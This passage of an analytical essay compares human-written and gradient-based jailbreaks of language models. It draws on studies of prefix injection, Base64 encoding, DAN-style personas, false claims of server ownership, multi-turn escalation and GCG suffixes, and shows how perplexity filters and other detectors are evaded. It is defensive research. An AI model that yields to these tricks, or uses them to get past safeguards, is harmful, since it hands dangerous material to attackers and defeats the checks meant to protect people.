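Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. Prefix injection worked on GPT-4 for 22% of them. When the required opening was just "Hello!", the rate fell to 6%, close to the 3% for the requests alone. Forbidding the words that refusals normally contain worked for 25% of the requests, while reversing those rules worked for none. These percentages represent only seven or eight successes against two or fewer, but both comparisons fit the theory.

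GCG exploits the same conflict. It searches for suffixes that make an agreeable opening likely, which users request in a sentence with prefix injection. Competing objectives therefore explain why both kinds of jailbreak exist, but don't by themselves give prose an advantage. Prose has an advantage because instruction-following training already lets anyone steer the model with a sentence, while GCG needs about 256,000 evaluations to find tokens with a similar effect. However, in the 2023 transfer tests, simply asking GPT-3.5 to start with "Sure, here's" worked far less often than the best suffix. DAN and similar prompts add a character, detailed rules and a required label at the start of each reply to this kind of request.

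More training of the same kind may not remove the conflict. Wei and colleagues point to the method behind InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. Simplified, it adjusts the model to maximize

reward − β · (distance from the original model) + γ · (skill at predicting ordinary text)

The reward term in the training formula comes from human preferences, including preferences for safe answers. The other two terms keep the model close to its earlier state so that it doesn't lose its abilities. Safety training is therefore a compromise between following these preferences and preserving abilities, and training a larger model with the same formula involves the same compromise.

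Wei and colleagues couldn't look inside GPT-4 or Claude, so they could only infer this conflict from the models' answers. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) looked for it in the attention heads, the individual units of a model's attention mechanism. It studied jailbreaks that get a model to continue a text, and traced them to a tension between the model's tendency to continue and its trained tendency to refuse.

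### Abilities that safety training missed

A model learns from an enormous range of text before safety training, which uses a much narrower range of examples. The clearest example of this gap is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned it from the internet, and it answered 34% of the harmful requests when Wei and colleagues encoded them and asked for encoded replies. GPT-3.5 answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read them. The more capable model was easier to attack this way because it had gained an ability that its safety training didn't adequately cover.

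The same gap exists for readable prose as for encoded text. A user can replace a sensitive word with a rarer synonym, translate the request, or ask for the information in an unusual format. Asking for a Wikipedia article with a suitable title worked for half of the requests to GPT-4 but none of those to Claude v1.3.

Claude v1.3 also resisted every role-play attack, including a popular one that worked on GPT-4 75% of the time. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and it even refused a harmless request presented that way. But a combination of other tricks worked on 84% of the requests, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks tested succeeded. That last result overstates a real attacker's chances, because an attacker wouldn't know in advance which attack to choose. Still, it shows that blocking one family of jailbreaks gave little protection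 overall.

Combinations of jailbreak tricks are hard to train against because there are so many. Ten tricks, used alone or together, give 1,023 possible combinations, and each can be worded in countless ways. A person can try a new combination in a minute.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested combinations of three techniques on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model trained to reason about safety before it answers: asking for a table comparing good and bad responses, giving the model an expert persona, and telling it to rate its own confidence. The table alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm (14.3%), and all three together succeeded in five (71.4%). With only seven categories, each containing ten prompts, these percentages are less precise than they look. The table and the confidence rating also succeeded in five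 categories without the persona.

Shida and colleagues think the extra tasks overload the model and leave it less capacity to reason about safety. Their experiment can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that safety training included few prompts that combined tasks this way. Either way, the attacker benefited because the model was ready to handle complicated instructions.

This explains how jailbreaks get past training in principle, but the tricks of 2023 don't necessarily work on every model of 2026. FAR.AI's failure to jailbreak two leading models in July suggests that developers have blocked many of the easy methods. Wei and colleagues claimed only that larger models and more data wouldn't be enough to prevent jailbreaks. They argued that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode Base64 won't detect a harmful request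 written in it.

### When the claim would justify the request

Some lies work because they would make the request legitimate if they were true. Both Shida and colleagues and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which extends the theory in *Jailbroken*, treat false educational purposes as a case of competing objectives. That explanation fits a student who wants a recipe for explosives, but it fits poorly for a user who falsely claims to own a server. If the user did own the server, helping would be both helpful and safe, so the two objectives agree. The model goes wrong earlier, when it accepts a claim it can't check.

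A developer can't fix this by telling the model to distrust everyone. Let *p* be the share of people making a claim who are telling the truth, *B* the benefit of helping an honest user, and *H* the harm of helping a liar. Helping is worthwhile on average if

*p* · *B* > (1 − *p*) · *H*

Suppose 98% of the people who say they own a server are telling the truth, and helping a liar does 20 times as much harm as helping an honest owner does good. The expected benefit per request is then 0.98 and the expected harm is 0.40, so the model should help everyone, including the liars. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the expected harm rises to 20 and the model should refuse everyone. These numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests why so many recorded pretexts involve security testing. Breaking into computers with permission is a common job, so a model that refused everyone who claimed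 to do it would fail many honest customers, whereas nobody has a comparable everyday reason to make nerve gas.

Research on models' internal activations suggests two ways a jailbreak could work. The model may still represent the request as harmful but answer anyway, or the jailbreak may make the model represent the request as harmless. *HARC* (2026) measured one direction in the activations linked to harmfulness and another linked to refusal, mainly in a Llama 3.1 and a Qwen 2.5 model. The two directions diverged sharply in some layers. *HARC* therefore hypothesizes that certain successful jailbreaks could suppress refusal whether or not the signal of harm remains.

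*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) supports the idea that recognizing harm is separate from refusing. It compared three jailbreaking methods, including how much each changed a model's weights. All three made models answer nearly every harmful request, but the models differed in how well they could still judge whether a prompt was harmful. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which successful attacks weakened the signals of refusal and moved the model's internal representations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones.

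A convincing claim of ownership probably works mainly by making the request look harmless. In the Talos case of the bulk mailer, the model objected until told that the recipients were the mailer's own users, then explained why its ethical objection no longer applied. That explanation would be unnecessary if the model had merely lost its ability to refuse. But a model's stated reasoning is imperfect evidence of what happens inside it, and none of these studies measured a model's activations in response to a false claim of ownership.

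If the model still detects harm in the request, developers can try to connect that signal more firmly to refusal. This won't help if the lie has led the model to classify the request as harmless, because then there is no signal of harm to connect.

### Conversations in which no message looks harmful

In gradual escalation, the attacker spreads the harmful purpose over several messages. The model predicts each token from everything before it, including its own earlier answers, so after three helpful replies about a topic, a fourth is more likely than a sudden refusal. Prefix injection exploits the same tendency, but there the attacker dictates a single agreeable phrase instead of first obtaining real answers.

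The later messages can also be very short. "Explain the last step in more detail" is harmless unless the last step was part of making a weapon, and someone who reads only that message can't tell whether it was.

Shida and colleagues found a related effect when a model uses tools. They inserted harmful tool calls into otherwise legitimate tasks and report that the model was vulnerable 98.8% of the time, though they don't say how many cases they tested. They call this "contextual inertia", meaning that once the model expects legitimate work, it checks each step less carefully.

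Escalation also causes trouble for detectors. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that, unusually, uses gradients for defense. It adds "Sure" after the user's message, computes how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply likelier, and compares that change with the one harmful requests typically produce. They applied it to 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks, scoring a few user messages at a time.

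The detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.98 when the innocent conversations were tidy ones that another model had written about subjects like cooking and travel. This means it rated a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent conversation 98% of the time. The score fell to 0.76 when 2,000 real chatbot conversations replaced the artificial ones. The alarm threshold that had suited the artificial conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones. A few of those may have been genuine jailbreaks, but most were false alarms.

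Sheta and colleagues then tested the detector on 149 successful attacks by an automated version of Crescendo. When it scored each message separately, it did no better than guessing. When it scored longer stretches of conversation, it did even worse, rating the attacks as more innocent than ordinary chats. The attacks fooled the detector, though nobody had designed them to, because the user's messages stayed close to ordinary ones until the model produced the harmful answer.

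However, the detector checked only the user's messages. A successful jailbreak has to produce harmful material in the model's answer, so a filter that checks answers has a better chance of catching it. Such a filter works best on material that is dangerous whoever reads it, such as a weapon recipe, and less well on a server security report that is useful to both the server's owner and an attacker.

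### How a filter measures strangeness

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*(token | preceding tokens))

Perplexity is calculated over every token in the text. If the model gave each token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Ordinary prose scores low because the beginning of a sentence often makes the next word easy to guess. The tokens in a GCG suffix are very hard to predict, so it scores high.

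Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens, each with probability 0.1, followed by 20 odd tokens, each with probability 0.0001. The ordinary part has a perplexity of 10 and the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000. To score the whole prompt, the formula averages the logarithms:

0.8 × 2.303 + 0.2 × 9.210 = 3.684, and exp(3.684) ≈ 40

An innocent message with a few unusual names could easily score 40. An attacker could lower the prompt's score further by adding ordinary text. With 980 ordinary tokens before the same suffix, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only 11.5. A filter therefore has to divide the text into short windows, perhaps ten tokens each, and find the one with the highest perplexity. Any window entirely inside the suffix still scores 10,000, however much harmless text surrounds it.

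### What the early filters caught

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested such filters within weeks of GCG's release in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They scored whole prompts and windows of ten tokens on five small open models. The windowed filter caught essentially every GCG prompt on all five, and the whole-prompt filter did almost as well. GCG's test requests are usually a single sentence, so there was little ordinary text to dilute the suffix.

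The perplexity filter flagged only messages with higher perplexity than any plain harmful request in the test set, so all of those requests passed, including the ones that openly asked for help with crimes. The filter was not designed to judge what a message asks for.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG prompts, 79 human-written jailbreaks for GPT-4 and roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but so did some ordinary prompts, especially those that were very short or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

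To reduce these false alarms, they trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length. Very short messages with high perplexity are usually innocent, but GCG prompts have high perplexity and are fairly long. In the final test, the classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts, excluding ten whose suffix was only a row of exclamation marks. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which were similar to ordinary prompts in both perplexity and length. That sample is small, but a larger one would hardly change the result, because a false claim of permission is ordinary text.

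A filter can also flag prompts for being long and fluent, a description that fits DAN and its descendants well. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, part of the instructions for its NeMo Guardrails software, describes a rule that divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and raises an alarm if the result is above 89.79. With a perplexity of 20, a prompt of length 3,000 scores 150 and triggers the alarm, while one of length 100 scores 5 and passes. The rule caught 31% of a mixed collection of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7.4% of other prompts. A short prompt claiming that the user owns the server would not trigger it.

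Companies can also filter messages by meaning, using a second language model to judge whether a message is harmful. Such a model might recognize the DAN jailbreak. But a filter that reads only the message can't tell the real owner of a server from an impostor who types the same words.

### Why false alarms matter

Most requests to a chatbot aren't attacks, so even a fairly accurate filter mostly flags innocent ones. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 90% of malicious requests while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, the filter catches 90 of the 100 malicious ones and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 innocent ones. Less than 2% of the 5,085 flagged requests are malicious.

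Jain and colleagues found that their windowed filter wrongly flagged an average of 8.9% of ordinary instructions, and the whole-prompt version flagged 6.3%. They concluded that a company couldn't simply block every prompt the filter flagged, but could send those prompts for further checks.

The result depends heavily on how common the attack is. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) cites real chatbot logs in which 3% to 10% of inputs were toxic or unsafe, a much broader category than jailbreaks. NVIDIA's software also includes an anti-GCG filter that scores the beginning and end of a prompt separately. NVIDIA reports that the filter caught 49 of 50 GCG-style prompts and wrongly flagged only 0.04% of ordinary ones. However, the detection rate was guaranteed, because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest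 perplexity among those same 50 prompts. The false-alarm rate is more informative because it comes from other data, although NVIDIA warns that it would be significantly higher for code and for languages other than English.

The table combines these detection and false-alarm rates with figures for how common the attacks are. Those figures are invented, except for 1 in 20, which falls within the range from the logs.

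| What the filter looks for | How common it is | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flagged requests that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Toxic or unsafe requests | 1 in 20 | 90% | 5% | 49% |
| GCG suffixes | 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 0.04% | 71% |
| GCG suffixes | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

A filter like NVIDIA's could easily stop most suffixes, but nearly all of its alarms would be false if suffixes are as rare as the records of misuse suggest. A company that never sees suffixes has little reason to install a filter for them, so it is harder to argue that filters explain their absence.

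### Can an optimizer write fluently?

An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can tell the optimizer to avoid strange text. Jain and colleagues tried this by adding perplexity to GCG's score:

*L* = (1 − α) · *L*(compliance) + α · *L*(perplexity)

A larger α, the weight on fluency, makes the suffix more fluent but less effective. At α = 0.1, nearly all the suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Raising α further soon made the suffixes less effective than no suffix. Shortening them from 20 tokens to 10 helped. The shorter suffixes worked 52% of the time without a filter, and 32% passed the windowed filter. If working and passing that filter were independent, about 17% of attempts would do both.

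That test covered one 2023 optimizer, and later ones handle the constraint better. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko et al., 2024) proposed more realistic rules for comparing attacks. Every jailbreak has to pass a fluency filter, and the comparison counts each attack's total computation. The filter measures perplexity from how often short sequences of tokens occur in real text, not from a language model's predictions. This holds every target model to the same standard and lets researchers see which part of a prompt looks odd.

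Boreiko and colleagues adapted existing attacks to rules that require fluent prompts. They found lower success rates against models with modern safety training than earlier papers had reported. But attacks that search token by token, as GCG does, still clearly outperformed attacks in which a language model writes the prompt, so optimization is still useful when prompts must be fluent.

A suffix can pass a fluency filter by avoiding extremely rare sequences and still make no sense. Methods such as AutoDAN and AdvPrompter aim for suffixes that read naturally, and AdvPrompter trains a model to write them.

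Even suffix attacks designed to be fluent leave detectable traces. Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected 1,012 suffix attacks from five methods, most of them designed to be fluent, and matched them with innocent prompts of similar perplexity. This matching ensured that whole-prompt perplexity could not distinguish the two groups, but the best windowed filters still had ROC-AUC scores of 0.77 to 0.91, depending on the model.

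Their own detector measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. It compares this with the model's usual uncertainty, then keeps a running total of the excess:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ)

Here *Z*ₜ measures how far the uncertainty at token *t* is above its usual level, in standard units. In ordinary text the ups and downs mostly cancel, so the total keeps returning to zero. If each of the 20 tokens in a suffix is half a unit above the usual level, no single token stands out, but the total reaches 10. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.91, better than the best windowed filter on four of six models. In a separate comparison on Llama 2, a running total of ordinary surprise worked better than a running total of uncertainty, so most of the improvement came from adding up small deviations.

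A future attack could try to keep this total low too, and an optimizer may evade any particular detector its user knows about. But each added constraint brings the optimized text closer to ordinary writing, which people can already produce without an optimizer. A fluent suffix might still be more effective than a lie about owning a server, but it can't be much less conspicuous.

### Did filters keep suffixes out of real misuse?

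Perhaps suffixes are rare because AI companies filtered them out. The filters took little compute, worked well against standard GCG, and were available within weeks. Criminals might have tried a few suffixes in 2023, found that they failed, and gone back to prose.

There is some evidence that companies took perplexity filtering seriously. NVIDIA offers perplexity rules that customers have to switch on, but its instructions don't include figures on how many do. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0, though testing the filter doesn't mean the company deployed it. The tests covered prompt injection, not jailbreaks, and some of the automated attacks produced readable text, so the results aren't a good measure of how well the filter stops gibberish.

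None of this shows that a leading chatbot ever ran a perplexity filter on its users' messages. The lack of an announcement proves little, because a company might keep such a filter secret. A better clue that OpenAI had no such filter on GPT-3.5 is that the new GCG suffixes Meade and colleagues computed in 2024 still worked on it, months after the first filters appeared. The suffixes should have failed if OpenAI had been blocking high-perplexity text on that service. However, OpenAI could have treated its public chat window differently from the access that researchers use.

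The records from attackers' own machines are harder to reconcile with the filtering theory, because a filter at an AI company can block a message but can't delete it from the sender's computer. If the operators in the Talos files had tried suffixes and failed, their saved histories should have included those attempts alongside the lies. Google's reports also include failed attempts, and the ones it described in January 2025 used publicly available jailbreak prompts.

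Filters could still have deterred attackers who had heard that suffixes no longer worked and so never tried one, and logs would not show this. But only attackers who knew about suffixes and wanted to use them could have been deterred this way, and the operators in the Talos files were getting what they wanted by typing that the work was authorized.

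## Which kind of attack is stronger when effort is not limited

Attackers often choose a tool because it takes little effort, so logs of their attacks aren't enough to determine which kind of jailbreak is strongest. Gradient-based jailbreaks might be rare because they take too much effort, or because they work badly even with enough effort. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing both kinds of attack with plenty of time and computing power.

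With unlimited effort, neither kind of attack would be stronger, because a program that tried every possible text would also try every sentence a person could write. The practical question is which method works better with a large but limited amount of effort. The claim that human-written jailbreaks are stronger could mean that people find better attacks than gradient-based methods do, that meaningful text works better than gibberish, or that attackers who can only query a model do better than those with access to its internals. Most head-to-head tests mix at least two of these separate claims.

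### Old prompts against new searches

The first large comparison seemed to favor gradient-based attacks. *HarmBench* (2024) ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. GCG, a gradient-based attack, had the highest average success rate, 54.3%. The method labeled "Human" averaged 27.3%, barely more than the roughly 25% for requests with no jailbreak.

However, "Human" in that test was a fixed set of DAN-style prompts that users had shared online, with each forbidden request pasted in, and no people took part. Developers had had plenty of time to respond to these prompts. The November 2023 update that stopped most well-known jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 cut their success rate in this test from 24.5% to 2.8%. The forbidden requests alone worked 33.0% of the time on the updated model, so adding a well-known jailbreak made the model much more likely to refuse.

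The averages also cover different models. GCG needs a model's weights, so its average leaves out closed models such as Claude and GPT-4, but the average for the human prompts includes them. The first row of this table gives the averages for only the 19 open models on which all four methods ran.

| Target | GCG | TAP | PAIR | Recycled human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 open models | 54.3% | 51.2% | 45.7% | 34.0% |
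| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | 69.5% | 66.5% | 58.8% | 66.0% |
| R2D2, a similar model trained against GCG | 5.5% | 60.8% | 48.0% | 13.6% |

On the same models, GCG leads TAP, which uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a readable prompt, by only three points. The genetic version of AutoDAN, which adapts handwritten jailbreaks, averages 52.3%. So the recycled prompts were probably weak because nobody adapted them, not because people wrote them.

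The individual rows show something the average doesn't, which is that the attack that looks stronger depends heavily on which one the developer prepared for. Llama 2's developers had trained it against several rounds of attacks by people, and it resisted readable prompts much better than GCG. R2D2's developers instead kept computing new GCG suffixes during training and taught the model to refuse them, which took 16 hours on eight graphics cards. GCG then nearly stopped working, but TAP still succeeded 60.8% of the time.

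### Thirty minutes in a chat window

For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) recruited experienced human red-teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. Each person had a chat window, no access to the model's internals, and at most 30 minutes per request. If the first person got only part of an answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result.

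Six attack programs ran on the same 240 requests at their default settings. The targets were three versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different published defense. One defense, RR, disrupts the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text, so the answer often turns into gibberish. LAT trains the model to stay safe while an attacker tampers with its activations. DERTA trains it to break off a harmful answer partway through and refuse.

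| Defense | People | GCG | PAIR | Any of the six programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% | 68.3% |

Human attackers beat the combined score of all six attack programs on every defense, and a successful attack took them about 13 to 17 minutes on average. Their jailbreaks also faced stricter checks, since each had to be accepted by two human reviewers and a language model, while a program's jailbreak needed only one reviewer and the model.

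But people could hold a conversation, an advantage unrelated to being human. About 92% of their successes took more than one message, while every program had to succeed with a single message. People also changed tactics when a defense blocked them. One person found that RR reacted to particular words, so they defined new words for the same things and used those to ask the question. The programs never adjusted to the defense in this way. Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as "a declaration that human red teaming is superior" and note that human attackers cost far more than the programs did.

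The test doesn't cleanly compare meaningful prompts with gibberish either. Obfuscation, one of the tactics that worked on all the defenses, includes writing a request in symbols that only look like ordinary letters.

### What extra turns can do

More recent tests suggest how much of that advantage could come from conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, using both single prompts and attacks that adapted over several turns. Moving from single prompts to multi-turn attacks raised the success rate from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro.

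The two tests used different sets of attacks, so these increases aren't purely an effect of the extra turns. Single prompts succeeded more often than conversations against all three of Amazon's Nova models in the test. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters that a company might add to a finished product.

*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article's headline mentions success rates of up to 88%. That figure probably comes from Conley and Chang, whose highest multi-turn rate was 88.30% across many kinds of harm, so it can't be taken as the rate for questions about biological weapons.

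### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues ran the most ambitious comparison in October 2025. They took 12 published defenses, most of which had reported success rates near zero for attackers, and asked what would happen if the attacker knew about the defense and had a large budget. They used four families of attack:

- **Gradients.** They ran GCG as its inventors had described it.
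- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model without safety training proposed a text, saw the target's response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It did this in 32 separate sessions for each test case, and training then made the approaches that scored well more likely. The attacker model also received the methods section of the paper describing the defense.
- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising texts from earlier attempts, and another model rated the results from 1 to 10. The search stopped after at most 800 queries to the target.
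- **People.** More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Reinforcement learning also uses gradients, but only those of the attacker model. The attack is black-box because it never needs the target's weights. It does need the target's answers and, in these experiments, usually the probabilities of its output tokens, which an ordinary chatbot user wouldn't see.

The researchers tested each defense only against the attacks they thought most likely to work. The table gives the results for the three families of automated attacks.

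| Defense | How it tries to stop attacks | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimization | Reinforcement learning; gradients | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
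| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text makes a model forget a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
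| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

The success rate of search depends on the model behind the defense. Most of the rates in the table are for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Llama 3.3. When the defenses protected GPT-5 Mini, search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. It succeeded only 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, so much of the resistance came from the model itself.

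Li and colleagues had tested Circuit Breakers under the name RR. In their experiment, GCG succeeded 2.9% of the time and people 51.7%, while the reinforcement-learning attack a year later reached 100%. The two experiments differed in budget and scoring, so their results aren't directly comparable. Even so, they make it unlikely that people had found every working attack in 2024, or that automated attacks are weak in general.

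The successful automated attacks quoted in the paper are mostly readable. One was written as a workplace policy requiring an extra step before the assistant could finish the user's task. Even with a large budget and no instruction to write like a person, the search program mostly produced tricks that people already knew. It also tried encodings, foreign languages and odd formats, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy.

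### Five hundred people against one program

The contest had 40 challenges. In each, an AI agent worked on a task for a user, and the participant wrote text that the agent would come across, such as the contents of a message. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise the text and try again. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest one on each challenge won $200. The overall winner received $8,000.

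Nasr and colleagues had results from both the contest and the search program for 29 combinations of model, task and defense. The program succeeded on 69% of these within its 800 queries, while the contest participants together succeeded on all 29.

Those two figures compare one run of a program with hundreds of people. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *q* of breaking a system, the chance that at least one of them does so is

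1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 200 people each have an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. A crowd can therefore get a nearly perfect score even if most of its members fail. The program might also have done much better with several independent runs, since its results varied a lot between runs.

Comparing the program with individuals gives a much closer result. Of the three people who attempted all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75%, about two more combinations than the program, and the program beat the other two people. Even this comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some challenges than others.

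Whether it is fair to pool people's results depends on what the defender needs to know. A company with a public chatbot faces many attackers, and one success may be enough if the person who finds it shares it. For that company, the pooled figure of 100% is more relevant, but it isn't evidence that a typical person attacks better than a program.

All the human results also concern prompt injection. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were mainly defenses against jailbreaks, and no contest participant attacked either of them. People may be just as good at jailbreaks, as the 2024 results suggest, but the contest didn't test this. It also didn't directly compare human attacks with gradient-based ones.

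### What derivatives add

Nasr and colleagues tried gradient-based attacks on only one of the 12 defenses, RPO. They considered such attacks still unreliable on language models and generally recommended working directly with text. Carlini, who ran the gradient experiments, has more experience with these attacks than almost anyone, so the decision not to use them on the other 11 defenses is informative, though it isn't evidence that they would have failed.

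On RPO, the gradient-based attack, GCG, succeeded 96% of the time and the reinforcement learning attack 98%. Both rates are too close to the maximum for the difference to mean much, but GCG can clearly be very effective when it has the weights and a suitable target. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) found that, at equal compute on Llama 2, a simple local search without gradients succeeded 42% of the time and GCG 45%.

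*HarmBench* also tests several gradient-based methods besides GCG, which helps isolate the effect of derivatives. Three of them, PEZ, GBDA and UAT, averaged between 29% and 31% on the 19 open models, where the bare requests averaged about 29%. Using the models' derivatives therefore gave these three methods almost no advantage. AutoPrompt, GCG's narrower predecessor, averaged 43.7%.

GCG's strength therefore seems to come mostly from testing a huge number of suffixes. Using derivatives to choose them saves some time, but a program that tests hundreds of thousands can succeed even if many of its guesses are bad.

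GCG beat TAP and PAIR on Llama 2, but that doesn't show that gradients were necessary. GCG searches through individual tokens, while TAP and PAIR search through readable prompts. The local search without gradients also searched through tokens, and it too found odd strings that Llama 2 was vulnerable to.

Better gradient-based methods, like those AI agents designed in *Claudini*, may still appear. But such methods would have to be much stronger to make up for needing the model's weights, since the best black-box attacks already break most published defenses.

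### When a model writes the persuasion

People no longer have to write persuasive jailbreaks themselves, and some had already stopped in 2024. One of the red-teamers in the study by Li and colleagues had another language model write fake scholarly articles, then used them to convince the target that harmful ideas were harmless. The study counts the result as a human jailbreak, although a model wrote the most persuasive part after a person chose the strategy.

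OpenAI has since trained a model to do the whole job. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that learned by playing against varied defender models. The attacker earned a reward for making a defender fail in a way that a realistic attacker could cause. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

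Like a person in a chat window, GPT-Red can send a draft attack to the target, see what happens and edit it. In one attack, it wrote a fake search result that imitated the target model's private reasoning and cited an invented policy. The target then treated this text as its own earlier reasoning and sent out simulated user data.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people using scenarios from a contest in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models in that contest. Only 8,648 attempts (about 3%) worked, but some worked against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

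GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, roughly matched the human red-teamers when it made a single attack per scenario. It did better when it could test its drafts on the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the human red-teamers. Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had written that people were often more successful than automated attackers.

This comparison also covers only prompt injection, and the company that built GPT-Red ran it. Giving people and models equal budgets is hard too, because people, unlike models, tire after a few dozen attempts. But a company or criminal who wants the strongest attack doesn't care whether the comparison was fair, so a model's ability to keep trying for longer at an acceptable cost is part of its strength.

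There is good evidence that AI models can jailbreak other models, but less evidence that they do it better than people. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes an experiment in which four reasoning models tried to jailbreak other models through conversation, with an overall success rate of 97.14%. In *AgenticRed* (2026), an AI system designed its own attack methods without access to any closed model. One of these methods then succeeded on every test request against several closed models, including GPT-5.1. Five human annotators checked a sample of the results, but no human attackers competed.

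Newer models resist jailbreaks better but are not immune. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an attacker model with no human expert involved, and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Most attacks failed, but the attacker still obtained 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5. The two models differed more in their resistance to persuasion than in their resistance to a search that adapted to their answers. FAR.AI failed to jailbreak Fable 5 a month later, but it was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are much harder to get than occasional harmful answers.

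People invented most of the tactics used in the strongest semantic attacks, but models now apply and combine them more persistently than people do, so "human-written" no longer describes these attacks well.

### Which claim holds up

The most direct evidence that human attackers outperform gradient-based attacks comes from 2024, when red-teamers did far better than GCG against three defended models. But the red-teamers could hold conversations and adapt, while GCG was limited to one message and its default settings. None of these studies tested GCG with the same flexibility, so we don't know how much of the gap came from human skill. The comparison is also becoming less useful, because the main alternative to a skilled human attacker is now another language model.

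Black-box search can't beat white-box search in general, because an attacker who has a model's weights can ignore them and run any black-box attack. But the tests do support the claim that today's methods gain little from gradients. In the closest comparisons, an attacker without gradients loses a few percentage points at most, and can work directly on a closed model.

The remaining claim, that meaning beats gibberish, fits the evidence best. TAP kept working on a model that had learned to resist GCG. The automated attacks that broke most of the 12 defenses produced mainly readable text, as does GPT-Red. Llama 2 is an exception, and so is the finding mentioned earlier that token-level searches beat model-written prompts even under a fluency filter. But developers can train a model to resist odd strings without making it less useful to ordinary customers, and they can't do that for every plausible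 explanation. Against models whose developers have prepared for both kinds of attack, readable ones are probably stronger, whether a person or a program writes them.

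## What the mismatch means for threat modeling

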